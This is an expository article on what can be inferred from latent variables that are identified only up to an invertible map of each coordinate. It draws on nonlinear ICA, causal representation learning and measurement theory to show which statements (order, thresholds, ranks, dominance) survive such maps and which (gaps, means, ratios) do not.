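# What can be read from latent variables known only up to an invertible map of each coordinate

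## Why latent variables are recovered only up to an elementwise map

A latent variable model explains observed data through a smaller number of unmeasured quantities. The observations might be the pixels of a photograph of a ball in front of a lamp, and the latent variables, or latents, might be the size of the ball and the brightness of the lamp. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives an example from biology in which the observations are the expression levels of genes in a cell, and the latents are biological processes that turn groups of genes up or down.

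In symbols, and leaving out measurement noise, the model is

X = f(Z), with Z = (Z_1, …, Z_n).

Here Z_1 to Z_n are the true latents, and the decoder f, called the mixing function in older literature, maps them to the observation X = f(Z). A learner sees only X. It fits its own decoder f̂, and the inverse of f̂, the encoder, turns each observation into learned latents Ẑ = f̂⁻¹(X). Two research fields study what Ẑ reveals about Z. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) assumes that the latents are statistically independent, at least given some further variable. Causal representation learning allows the latents to cause one another. Both fields have identifiability theorems. A model is identifiable up to a class of maps if unlimited data determine the latents except for an unknown map from that class. In most of these theorems, the class is the elementwise maps, which apply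 a separate invertible function to each latent.

### A decoder can absorb any invertible function

Take an invertible function h and apply it to the first latent alone. Then

X = f(Z_1, Z_2, …, Z_n) = f(h⁻¹(h(Z_1)), Z_2, …, Z_n) = f̂(h(Z_1), Z_2, …, Z_n),

where f̂ first undoes h and then does what f did. Suppose Z_1 is the diameter of the ball in centimetres and h is the cube. The second model gives a ball of 2 cm the value 8 and a ball of 3 cm the value 27, and its decoder takes a cube root before it draws anything. The two models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures can favour one over the other.

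The decoder can absorb any invertible map m of the whole vector Z in the same way, including maps that blend lamp and ball into two meaningless coordinates. In Moran and Aragam's general statement, Z and m(Z) cannot be distinguished from the data if the new decoder, f ∘ m⁻¹, still belongs to the class of decoders that the model permits and m(Z) still has a distribution that the model permits. Proving identifiability therefore requires restrictions that exclude the blending maps. The common ones concern independence, which latents affect which observations, or which latent an experimenter disturbed. None of them fixes a unit of measurement, so they still allow elementwise maps.

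### Independence does not separate nonlinear latents

The obvious restriction is to demand that the learned latents be independent. For linear decoders this works, provided that at most one latent is Gaussian. For nonlinear decoders it fails, and Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, describe the standard counterexample, which goes back to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999). Start with two independent latents. Reshape each of them into a standard Gaussian variable, G_1 and G_2, by matching quantiles. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

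G'_1 = (G_1 − G_2)/√2 and G'_2 = (G_1 + G_2)/√2.

Suppose two independent latents are each mapped to a standard Gaussian, and the pair is then rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated pair is again two independent standard Gaussians. Mapping each one back to the distribution of the original latent gives two independent variables with exactly the original distributions, but each depends on both true latents. An input at the 84th percentile of both true latents lands at the 50th percentile of the first new variable and at about the 92nd of the second.

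The older Darmois construction makes independent coordinates directly from the data. It replaces the first observed variable with its quantile, and the second with its quantile among cases that share the same value of the first. The resulting coordinates are independent whatever the true latents were, and starting from a different variable gives different coordinates.

Linear ICA can recover non-Gaussian latents because rotating them has a detectable effect. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) points out that non-Gaussianity does not help in the nonlinear case, because a function of one variable can give that variable any distribution, so the shape of the distribution carries no information.

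### What auxiliary variables add

An auxiliary variable u is something observed alongside X, such as a class label or the time segment of a recording. We assume that the latents are independent given u and that their distributions change with u. If the standard deviation of G_1 doubles in the second half of the recording while that of G_2 stays the same, the rotated pair G'_1 and G'_2 correlate at 0.6 in that half, which violates the independence assumption and so reveals the rotation. Functions of G_1 alone and of G_2 alone remain independent in both halves.

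In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a theorem about variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn an encoder and a decoder together. Their model, iVAE, gives each latent z_i a distribution from an exponential family. The part of its log-density that depends on u is a sum of k terms T_ij(z_i)·λ_ij(u) and a normalising constant. The functions T_ij are the sufficient statistics. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, they are z and z². The coefficients λ_ij determine how the distribution changes with u.

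The key step is a subtraction. In the noise-free case, take the log density of an observation x under one value of u and subtract the log density of the same x under a reference value u_0. Everything that does not involve u cancels, including the volume factor that the unknown decoder contributes. What remains is a weighted sum of the T_ij(z_i) plus a constant. A second model that fits the data equally well must give the same differences. With nk + 1 suitably varied values of u there are enough of these equations to solve for the statistics:

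T(f⁻¹(x)) = A·T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + c for every x.

The tilde marks the second model, A is an invertible matrix, and c is a constant vector. For five latents with two statistics each, the theorem requires eleven values of u.

At this stage A may still mix the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues give conditions under which A reduces to a block permutation, which pairs each latent's statistics with those of a single latent in the other model. The conditions concern smoothness, and when each latent has only one statistic (k = 1), that statistic must also not be monotone. In that case the equation becomes, up to a scale factor and a constant, T_i(z_i) = T̃_i'(z̃_i'), where i' is the partner of i. The unknown function of each latent arises because the learner has to estimate T̃ as well as the decoder.

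The reduction fails in one familiar case, when the latents are Gaussian and only their means change with u. The rotated example shows why, since G'_1 and G'_2 stay independent in every segment when the variances are equal and constant. A corrigendum also withdraws the paper's original claim that the theorem covers discrete observations.

### What sparsity and interventions add

Zheng, Ng and Zhang restrict the decoder instead of using auxiliary variables. Their condition, structural sparsity, requires that for each latent, some set of observed variables share that latent and no other. Three observed variables that depend on latents (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) satisfy it, although each of them mixes two latents. The first and third share only latent 1, the first and second only latent 2, and the second and third only latent 3. The learner must choose a decoder with no more dependencies than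 the true one. Given enough variation in the decoder's derivatives, a solution that mixes the true latents would need more. An elementwise map needs exactly as many, since by the chain rule it multiplies the derivative of X_j with respect to latent i by a factor that is never zero.

Another kind of evidence comes from perfect interventions, which cut a latent off from its causes and draw its value from a new distribution. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that two distinct perfect interventions on each latent are enough to recover any number of latents up to an elementwise map. The learner doesn't need to know which latent each intervention targets, but it must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same latent. The ratio of the densities of two such datasets depends only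 on that latent, so it singles out one coordinate. It doesn't fix that coordinate's scale, because the ratio has the same value whether it is written as a function of Z_i or of h_i(Z_i). The paper also proves that no further interventional data would remove the remaining ambiguities.

New results still usually take this form. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that sufficiently diverse classes of observations identify the latents up to an elementwise transformation and a permutation, without assuming a parametric family for the latents or the decoder. Some theorems identify the latents up to scaling, but they require assumptions about the decoder's geometry or the exact shape of the latent distribution.

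### The equivalence class

The usual conclusion reads

Ẑ_i = h_i(Z_π(i)) for i = 1, …, n,

where π is a permutation of the indices and each h_i is an invertible function of one variable. The permutation is there because the numbering of latents was arbitrary from the start. If the latents form a causal graph, π must also carry the true graph onto the learned one.

Two models related by such a map are equivalent. The relation is symmetric, because the inverse of such a map has the same form, and transitive, because composing two such maps gives another. A theorem of this kind therefore places all models that fit the data in one equivalence class, but does not determine which of them a training run will reach. It also assumes an exact fit to the data distribution, which a real network only approaches.

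Khemakhem and colleagues remark that the undetermined function of each coordinate may not matter in many applications. Whether it matters depends on what one wants to read from the latents. A question about the latents can have a definite answer even though their values are not determined, a property that some authors call task identifiability.

### Why order survives, up to reversal

If the invertible map h_i is also continuous, and the values of the latent fill an interval, then h_i is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

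Let h be continuous and invertible on an interval I. Choose any two pairs of points in I, a < b and c < d, and slide the first pair steadily onto the second. For r between 0 and 1, put

s(r) = (1 − r)a + rc and t(r) = (1 − r)b + rd.

Both points stay inside I because an interval contains every point between any two of its members. Since s(r) < t(r) for every r, and an invertible function takes different values at different points, the difference h(t(r)) − h(s(r)) is never zero. It also changes continuously with r, so it cannot change sign. Therefore h(b) − h(a) and h(d) − h(c) have the same sign. Because the two pairs were arbitrary, h either preserves the order of every pair or reverses the order of every pair.

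The theorem's other assumptions usually imply continuity. If both decoders are continuous and have continuous inverses, the map from true to learned latents is also continuous. But each h_i can be increasing or decreasing, so high values of a true latent may correspond to low values of the learned one, and we cannot tell from the data whether they do.

### Where order is not guaranteed

The proof slid one pair of points onto the other, which requires the latent's values to fill an interval. Suppose instead that a latent takes values only in [0,1] and [2,3], as brightness might in photographs taken at noon and midnight but not at dusk. Define h(z) = z + 2 on [0,1] and h(z) = z − 2 on [2,3]. This function is invertible, and it is continuous with slope 1 wherever the latent has values, yet it swaps the two pieces, so 0.5 becomes 2.5 and 2.5 becomes 0.5. It preserves order within each piece but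 not between them. A different map could reverse one piece and leave the other alone, so the map can even be decreasing on one piece and increasing on the other. A theorem that yields a continuous invertible function on the whole real line excludes such maps, but data constrain a learned function only at the values that occur in them.

With several latents, the shape of their joint support (the set of combinations that occur) matters too. Many proofs show that, near each point, a learned latent responds to only one true latent. Brady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interaction Asymmetry* that this pairing cannot change between regions if the support is path-connected, meaning that a path within the support joins any two combinations. But path-connectedness is not enough, they explain, to make each learned latent a single function of the true latent it is paired with.

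On a C-shaped support, a learned latent can put values of Z_1 in the wrong order even though small changes in Z_2 never affect it. Suppose both arms of the C run from Z_1 = 0 to Z_1 = 3, with Z_2 between 2 and 3 on the upper arm and between 0 and 1 on the lower arm. Only a bar at the left, where Z_1 is below 1, joins them. Let the learned latent equal Z_1 everywhere except on the lower arm beyond the bar, where it equals Z_1 + (Z_1 − 1)². Then an upper-arm input with Z_1 = 2.5 gets the value 2.5, but a lower-arm input with Z_1 = 2 gets 3.

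*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out. One of them requires the support to stay path-connected when one latent is held constant, and the C violates it at Z_1 = 2. Convex open supports always meet the conditions on shape.

Discrete latents have no intervals, so continuity does not restrict how an invertible map can rearrange their values. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) accordingly counts a discrete latent as recovered if it is known up to an arbitrary invertible relabelling. A latent with four levels has 24 relabellings, of which one keeps the order and one reverses it.

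Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, show how far assumptions can shrink this freedom. Three binary latents have eight joint states, which can be permuted in 8! = 40,320 ways. A condition on which observations depend on which latents cuts these to 48, the reorderings of the latents combined with flips of 0 and 1 within individual latents. A monotonicity condition then removes the flips and leaves six reorderings. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage over continuous latents, whose numerical values have no stable meaning. The advantage is real, but the monotonicity condition is a substantive assumption. It requires each observed variable's response to be higher when all the latents it depends on are present than when any of them is missing.

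Some theorems recover vectors instead of single numbers. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders that build an image as a sum of images, one for each object. For two balls moving in a plane, the result separates the balls but recovers each ball's position only up to an invertible map of the plane. That map can turn or bend the axes, so a single learned coordinate may blend height with sideways position, and we can't read from it whether a ball is higher in one picture than in another. We can still tell whether the ball is in the same place in both pictures by comparing both of its learned coordinates.

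The remaining exception is methods that recover a non-invertible function of each latent variable. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) train a network to predict which segment of a time series a data point comes from. Their main theorem shows that the network's outputs equal q(Z_1), …, q(Z_n) up to an invertible linear map, which linear ICA can then undo. But q is typically a function like the square or the absolute value, so −2 and 2 become indistinguishable. If q is the square, −2 also gives a higher output than 1.

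When q depends only on the distance from zero and is strictly monotone in it, a corollary shows that the sign can also be recovered. The observations with Z_i = 0 form a surface that divides the space of observations in two, and labeling one side positive and the other negative recovers the order of Z_i's values up to reversal. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this procedure may be very difficult to carry out, and they scored the method on absolute values in their own simulations. Readers should therefore check whether a model recovers Z_i up to a monotone function or only its magnitude.

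### One map for each fitted model

A fitted model has one encoder, so the same unknown functions h_i apply to every observation. The same holds across environments if they share the decoder. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that interventions change the distribution of the latents, but that the same function f maps latents to observations in every environment. If a control group and a treated group share one encoder, their values of Ẑ_1 are on the same unknown scale, and comparisons of order between the groups are valid wherever h_1 is monotone.

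Two separately trained models may apply different elementwise maps to the same latent. For example, if one run learns the cube of Z_1 and another learns −exp(Z_1), inputs with true values 1, 2 and 3 get 1, 8 and 27 from the first model and roughly −2.7, −7.4 and −20.1 from the second. The second model may also store this latent under another index. Matthes and colleagues warn that without identifiability, different training runs may encode incompatible factors. With identifiability up to elementwise maps, the factors agree, and some function of one variable converts each latent of the first model into its counterpart in the second. Finding that function requires passing the same inputs through both encoders and comparing the outputs. Using a separate encoder for each environment creates the same difficulty, because a shift in Ẑ_1 between environments may come from the latents or only from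 a change in h_1.

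## How to test whether a statement survives the map

Suppose a fitted model gives photographs A, B and C the values 10, 6 and 3 on the latent that tracks the size of the ball. Someone concludes that the ball in A is larger than the ball in B, and that A exceeds B by more than B exceeds C. We can check whether the model supports these claims without seeing the true latents:

1. Write the statement in terms of the learned latents Ẑ_1, …, Ẑ_n.
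2. Replace each Ẑ_i by h_i(Ẑ_i), where h_i is any function that the identifiability theorem leaves open. Use the same h_i for every input.
3. Look for a choice of h_1, …, h_n that makes a true statement false or a false one true.

If no such choice exists, the statement survives. The inverse of an elementwise map is also elementwise, so the true latents are one possible result of step 2, and the statement has the same truth value for them as for the learned latents.

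Assume that the size latent has an increasing h. Then h(10) > h(6) for every such h, so the claim that A is larger than B survives. The claim about the gaps fails, because the learned gaps of 4 and 3 become 0.51 and 0.69 if h is the natural logarithm. One counterexample is enough to show that a statement fails, but showing that it survives requires an argument that covers every allowed function.

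Each latent has its own unknown function, so we can't compare two latents within one photograph. "The ball latent is higher than the lamp latent in photograph A" can change from false to true if h_1 adds a large constant to the ball latent and h_2 leaves the lamp latent unchanged. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) prove a stronger result in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*. If every coordinate has its own increasing map and no coordinate has a smallest or largest possible value, then for any two lists of values, some choice of maps carries one to the other. We therefore learn nothing from the latent values of a single input until we compare them with those of other inputs. The numbering of the latents is also arbitrary, so we have to identify a latent by what it tracks, such as the size of the ball, and not by its index.

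### Meaningfulness in measurement theory

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1930s, when a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and reached no agreement. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by classifying scales by the transformations they allow. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, allows any one-to-one relabelling. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any increasing function. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows a change of unit and of zero point, and a ratio scale, such as length, allows only a change of unit.

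Later measurement theorists turned this classification into a criterion for statements. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, call a statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation, applied independently to each scale in the statement. In their example, 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40 degrees. In Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, a ratio of about six, so "twice as hot" is meaningless for these scales.

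A meaningful statement can still be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example "my weight is 1000 times what it was a year ago", which is false in every unit.

Stevens ends by suggesting that we find the type of an unfamiliar scale by transforming its values and checking whether the scale still serves its purpose. If it does after we square or cube the values, it isn't an interval scale. The learned size of the ball isn't an interval scale, because its cube fits the pictures equally well.

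### Task identifiability

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, define a similar criterion for latent variable models, and theirs covers more than true-or-false statements. A task in their sense has two parts. A selection rule s picks points in the latent space, for example the encodings of some photographs. An output function t then computes something from the model, the data and the selected points, and the result may be a number, a yes or no, or a new image. Write θ for the decoder together with the latent distribution, and x for the data. By their Definition 3 the task is identifiable if

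t(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = t(θ', x, s(θ', x))

for every dataset x and every pair of models θ and θ' that imply the same distribution of observations.

Suppose two laboratories hold different but equivalent models. In the first laboratory's model, the size latent is a ball's diameter in centimetres, and in the second's it is the cube of that diameter. The laboratories agree on which of two photographs shows the larger ball. But if both set the size latent to 8 and draw the result, the first draws a ball of 8 cm and the second a ball of 2 cm, because the meaning of 8 depends on how each model encodes size.

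Their Proposition 3.1 reduces the comparison of all pairs of models to a check on one fitted model. Take that model, apply each map A that leaves the distribution of observations unchanged, and see whether the output changes. Here Aθ means the model whose latents are A(Z) and whose decoder undoes A first. The proposition also gives a sufficient condition with two parts:

- the selected points move with the map, so that s(Aθ, x) = A(s(θ, x));
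- the output stays the same when the model and the selected points move together.

Encodings of photographs satisfy the requirement on selection, but a constant such as 8 violates it. Adding a fixed amount to a latent generally changes the output too.

When the output is a truth value, task identifiability and meaningfulness amount to the same test. But for Stevens the class of maps depends on how someone assigned the numbers, for instance by seeing which mineral scratches which, while for a learned latent it depends on assumptions about the decoder and the latent distribution. If those assumptions are wrong, there may be no map in the class that takes the learned latents to the true ones, and a statement can pass the test and still be false of the true latents.

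### What each class of maps leaves standing

The larger the class of maps, the fewer statements survive. Statements that depend only on which inputs share a value survive any invertible function, including the piece-swapping functions that latents with gaps allow. Examples are "The lamp is equally bright in A and B" and the claim that a latent is independent of some other variable. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use this to show that one method of causal discovery is identifiable. The method fits a nonlinear ICA model to two observed variables and tests whether X_1 is independent of the second latent, as it should be if X_1 causes X_2 and not the reverse. An invertible function of that latent can't create or destroy independence, so both laboratories get the same result.

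Other statements require h to be monotone, but it doesn't matter whether h increases or decreases. If B lies between A and C on the true latent, it also lies between them on the learned one. The same holds for "the drug moved both patients in the same direction". We do need to know the direction of h for "the drug raised the latent in both patients", "A is higher than B" and "A is in the top tenth". One outside fact can be enough to determine it. For example, if we know which of two photographs shows the larger ball, we know the direction of the size latent for all photographs.

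The table below is cumulative: each row permits everything in the rows above it.

| Maps that remain possible | Scale type | Statements that become permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible function | Nominal | A and B share a value; the latent is independent of another variable |
| Any increasing or decreasing function | Ordinal, direction unknown | B lies between A and C; two changes have the same direction |
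| Any increasing function | Ordinal | A is higher than B; one group has the higher median |
| az + b with a > 0 | Interval | One gap is twice another; one group has the higher mean |
| az with a > 0 | Ratio | A has twice the value of B |
| Only z itself | No rescaling left | A has the value 5 |

Stevens has no separate name for an ordinal scale of unknown direction, though learned latents usually have this kind of scale. He allows the mode, the most frequent value, on nominal scales. This is right for discrete classes, but the peak of a continuous density can move to a different percentile even under an increasing map. The density of a standard normal latent peaks at 0, the 50th percentile. The density of its exponential peaks at about 0.37, which corresponds to −1 on the original latent, the 16th percentile.

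### Ranks contain everything that increasing maps preserve

Checking statements one at a time could go on forever. For a finite sample, we can instead use a shortcut that statisticians developed for hypothesis tests. *Testing*, a chapter of University of Washington lecture notes, explains it in general form. Two samples are equivalent if some map in the class carries one to the other. An invariant is a function that has the same value on equivalent samples. *Testing* calls an invariant maximal if it also has different values on any two samples that are not equivalent.

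Every invariant is a function of the maximal invariant. If two samples have the same maximal invariant, they are equivalent, so every other invariant also has the same value on both.

For continuous increasing maps and samples without ties, the ranks are a maximal invariant, meaning that two samples have the same ranks exactly when such a map carries one to the other. An increasing map leaves ranks unchanged because it preserves order. For the converse, consider the samples (1, 2, 10) and (5, 6, 7), which have the same ranks. Joining the points (1, 5), (2, 6) and (10, 7) with straight lines and continuing beyond the ends with slope 1 gives a continuous increasing function that carries the first sample to the second. The same construction works for any two samples with equal ranks.

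So any statement about values that survives all increasing maps must be true of both (1, 2, 10) and (5, 6, 7) or false of both, even though the upper gap is eight times the lower one in the first sample and equal to it in the second. Marichal and Mesiar extend the result to samples with ties, which are equivalent exactly when they have the same order and the same ties. If the latent has a smallest or largest possible value and the map must carry the range onto itself, we can also tell which inputs have that value.

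When each latent is known only up to its own increasing function, the maximal invariant is a table with one column of ranks per latent. For 500 photographs and four latents, any valid conclusion from the latent values alone can be computed from a 500-by-4 table of ranks. Tasks that also use the decoder, such as drawing new images, need a separate check. If we don't know whether each function is increasing or decreasing, each column is fixed only up to reversal, so rank r may become 501 − r when there are no ties. If the maps can be any invertible functions, each column shows only which photographs share a value.

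By this result, rank tests such as the Wilcoxon test survive the map, as Nikulin notes in *Rank test*. Rank correlation survives too. Stevens puts it under interval scales because it treats successive ranks as equally spaced, but the ranks never change, so by his own criterion of invariance it belongs with the ordinal statistics.

Whether a statement about a median survives the map can depend on how the median is defined. Marichal and Mesiar study functions that combine several values on one ordinal scale into a new value on that scale. If such a function is continuous and doesn't depend on the order in which we list the values, it must be an order statistic, such as the smallest or second smallest value. The median of an odd number of values is an order statistic, but the usual median of an even number is not, because it is the midpoint between the two middle values. The balls of 1, 2, 3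 and 4 cm have a median of 2.5, so a ball of 2.55 cm is above it. If we cube the sizes, the median is 17.5 and the same ball has the value 16.6, which is below it. Reporting the lower of the two middle values avoids the problem.

### The quantile as a standard coordinate

The two laboratories can remove most of their disagreement if each replaces its latent by a quantile. Choose a reference population and let F(z) be the share of it at or below z. Then u = F(z) runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the latent has a continuous distribution and the second laboratory's version is h(Z). If h is increasing, its quantile for the same input is

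P(h(Z) ≤ h(z)) = P(Z ≤ z) = u.

If h is decreasing, the inequality reverses and the quantile is P(Z ≥ z) = 1 − u. The quantile therefore depends on the unknown function h only through whether it is increasing or decreasing.

The coordinate u is uniformly distributed on the reference population, and the only continuous invertible maps of the unit interval onto itself that keep it uniform are g(t) = t and g(t) = 1 − t. Any such map is either increasing or decreasing. If g is increasing, the share of the population with g(u) at or below g(t) is t, because g preserves order and u is uniform. That share is also g(t), because g(u) is uniform, so g(t) = t. The same argument for a decreasing map gives g(t) = 1 − t.

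This is a one-dimensional case of Xi and Bloem-Reddy's general point that fixing the distribution of the latents leaves only the maps that preserve it. They use it to explain why linear ICA, which leaves the latent distributions open, has an ambiguity of scale, while classical factor analysis, which fixes a standard Gaussian, does not. The argument about u requires continuity. Without it, we could swap the lower and upper halves of the unit interval and still have a uniform distribution. A latent with a gap in its values at the median allows exactly this swap, and computing quantiles doesn't undo it.

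Differences between quantiles are well defined, and reversal changes only their sign. But u(b) − u(a) is the share of the reference population that lies above a and at or below b, not an amount of the latent. Which of two steps is larger can therefore depend on the reference population. If the latent is standard normal in that population, the step from 0 to 1 covers 34 percentage points and the step from 2 to 3 covers 2. If the mean is 2 and the spread is the same, the step from 0 to 1 covers 14 points and the step from 2 to 3 covers 34.

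Two groups can be compared by their quantiles only if both use the same reference population. If a hospital converts treated patients to quantiles among the treated and untreated patients to quantiles among the untreated, both sets of quantiles are uniform and any difference between the groups disappears. With a common reference, the average quantile of the treated group is the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient scores at least as high as a randomly chosen member of the reference population. The copula, which is the joint distribution of the quantiles of several latents, is also determined up to reversals of individual latents.

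*Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) describes a simple scale of this kind. It ranks ten reference rocks by which scratches which and numbers them from 1 to 10. A new rock gets the number of the softest reference rock that is harder than it. Averages of these numbers don't measure a physical amount of hardness, but anyone with the same ten rocks can reproduce them.

### Should scale types decide which statistics are allowed?

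Stevens then listed the statistics permissible for each type of scale, and Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, notes that most psychologists still learn his rules. Statisticians have attacked them for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collect the objections and argue that a scale type depends on the question we ask as well as on the data. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, and number 126 won. One guest used the number as a label when she checked it against her own ticket, and as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room.

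Velleman and Wilkinson's best-known example comes from Frederic Lord, who in 1953 imagined a professor accused of selling unusually low football numbers to the freshmen. The numbers are only labels on the field, but a statistician can sensibly average them because the complaint is about the numbers themselves. Velleman and Wilkinson also cite John Tukey's objection that measurements with slight calibration errors would no longer count as an interval scale and would therefore lose much of their information. Stevens himself conceded that means of ordinal data are often fruitful.

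Hand replies that the test should apply to statements rather than statistics, an idea he credits to Adams and colleagues (1965). Anyone can compute a mean, but only some claims about it survive the map, so a list of allowed statistics is too crude. If three cities have mean temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, the claim that the third city has the highest mean survives conversion to Fahrenheit. The claim that the first two means add up to the third does not, since 50 + 68 is not 86. In special cases, a comparison of means can survive even on an ordinal scale. Hand points out that if one group has the lower mean under every increasing map, the other group stochastically dominates it, which means that for every threshold, the share of the other group above that threshold is at least as large as the first group's.

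This reply seems right to us, but it does not refute a good part of the critics' case. Once an analysis reaches a conclusion, Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend checking whether the scale it requires is plausible for the data, which is close to the test at the start of this section.

Tukey's objection is weaker for learned latents than for ordinary measurements. A thermometer with small errors is still close to linear, and we have physical reasons to think so. But if a model doesn't fix the shapes of the decoder and the latent distributions, a coordinate that is close to linear in the true latent fits the data no better than its cube. The fit then contains no evidence about the latent's spacing that we would discard by calling it ordinal.

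If we know more about the map, we should test the statement against a smaller class of maps, which need not match one of Stevens's four types. Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse for actual research. The test also works for cases between the two. Suppose we know only that the slope of h lies between 1 and 2. A learned gap of 3 then corresponds to at least 3 on the true latent, and a learned gap of 1 to at most 2, so the claim that the first gap is larger survives. The claim would not survive if the learned gaps were 3 and 2, because the true gaps could then be 3 and 4.

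An engineer may want the average of Ẑ_1 to check whether an encoder's output stays within a numerical range. As in Lord's example, this question is about the numbers themselves, so the unknown map doesn't affect the answer. Researchers who publish an encoder can also treat it as an instrument, like Hand's ten rocks, and others who run it on the same photographs will get the same averages.

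## A single latent: order and thresholds survive, differences and averages do not

Suppose one latent has true values 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four photographs, A to D. Of three models that fit the data equally well, one might learn the value itself, another its base-2 logarithm, and a third minus its reciprocal. All three coordinates increase with the true latent.

| Photograph | z | log₂ z | −1/z |
|---|---|---|---|
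| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | −0.25 |
| D | 8 | 3 | −0.125 |
| Successive gaps | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

If the photographs are successive frames of a film, the latent speeds up in the first model, rises steadily in the second and slows down in the third. An increasing function can make the three gaps between consecutive photographs any positive numbers, so a claim about the sizes of gaps survives only if it is true for every choice of positive gaps. A few claims do survive. For example, the gap between A and D is larger than the gap between B and C in every model, because B and C lie between A and D. But when neither gap contains the other, either can be larger.

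The same problem affects claims that a gap has widened or narrowed. Suppose two pupils have true abilities of 1 and 4 in autumn, and 2 and 6 in spring. The gap between them grows from 3 to 4, but on the logarithmic scale it shrinks from 2 to 1.58. If we don't know the spacing of a test's scale, we can't tell from the scores whether the weaker pupil is catching up.

Ratios aren't preserved either. D's value is twice C's in the first model, one and a half times C's in the second and half of C's in the third. The most similar input, which many applications search for using learned latents, also changes between models. B is closest to A in the first model, equally close to A and C in the second, and closest to C in the third. Rescaling each latent to mean 0 and variance 1 doesn't help, because it changes only the unit and the zero point, not the relative sizes of the gaps.

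The order of the photographs is the same in all three models, and so are which photographs lie between which others and which inputs share a value. Every split at a threshold is also preserved. A threshold of 3 on the true latent separates A and B from C and D, and so does 1.58 on the logarithmic scale or −1/3 on the reciprocal one. The number has to change with the map. If we kept 3 on the logarithmic scale, no photograph would exceed it. We should therefore define a threshold by an input ("brighter than photograph B") or by a quantile.

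If the learned scale reverses the order of the true values, the upper and lower quartiles swap, but the median photograph and the set of photographs between the quartiles stay the same. For example, if seven photographs have true values z of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and a model learns −log₂ z, the median is the photograph with true value 8 on both scales. The lower quartile, here the second-lowest of the seven values, belongs to the photograph with true value 2 on the true scale and to the one with true value 32 on the learned scale.

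### When a comparison of means is safe

Even within one group, the average depends on the coordinate. The mean of 1, 2, 4 and 8 is 3.75, so photograph C, at 4, is above average. If the model learns the cube of the latent, the mean is 146.25 and C, at 64, is below average.

An invertible map of the latent can change which of two groups has the higher mean. Suppose one group has the values 1 and 16, and the other has 6 and 6. The means are 8.5 and 6, but the means of the base-2 logarithms are 2 and 2.58. The order reverses because the logarithm shrinks the gap between 6 and 16 more than the gap between 1 and 6.

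Group G's mean is at least as high as group H's under every increasing map for which both means exist if and only if G stochastically dominates H, meaning that for every threshold t, the share of G above t is at least as large as the share of H above t.

Dominance is enough because, at every quantile u between 0 and 1, the member of G is at least as high as the member of H. An increasing h preserves this order. Averaging h over u, with u drawn uniformly, gives each group's mean of h, so the mean for G is at least as high as the mean for H.

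For the converse, suppose that at some threshold t a smaller share of G than of H lies above t. Consider the S-shaped function

h(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(z − t))).

It is smooth and strictly increasing for every k > 0. As k grows, h approaches 0 below t and 1 above it, so the mean of h in each group approaches the share of that group above t. For large enough k, H therefore has the higher mean. (If some members sit exactly at t, we first move t up slightly.)

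In the example, half of the first group and all of the second lie above 3. With t = 3 and k = 2, the means are 0.51 and 1.00. With t = 10, they are 0.50 and 0.00, which reverses the ranking. When neither group dominates the other, we can choose a map that gives either group the higher mean.

We can check dominance for two groups of equal size by sorting both and comparing them position by position. The group (2, 16) dominates (1, 6), since 2 exceeds 1 and 16 exceeds 6, so its mean is higher under every increasing map. If the latent may be reversed, we need an outside fact to say which group is higher.

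The probability that a random member of one group exceeds a random member of the other, with ties counting half, also survives, even when neither group dominates. It depends only on order, and a reversal turns p into 1 − p. For (1, 16) against (6, 6) it is exactly one half, so neither group is ahead. In machine learning this probability is known as the area under the ROC curve. With more than two groups, the comparisons can form a cycle. For example, (2, 4, 9) beats (1, 6, 8), which beats (3, 5, 7), which beats (2, 4, 9), each with probability 5/9. Medians always give a consistent ranking, but they depend only on the middle of each group.

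### The dispute over happiness scales

In real data, often neither group dominates the other. Economists have long disputed how much this matters in practice for happiness surveys, which use scales whose spacing nobody knows. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the data almost never determine which of two groups has the higher average happiness. They point out that in large samples the estimated distributions of two groups almost always cross, so neither dominates.

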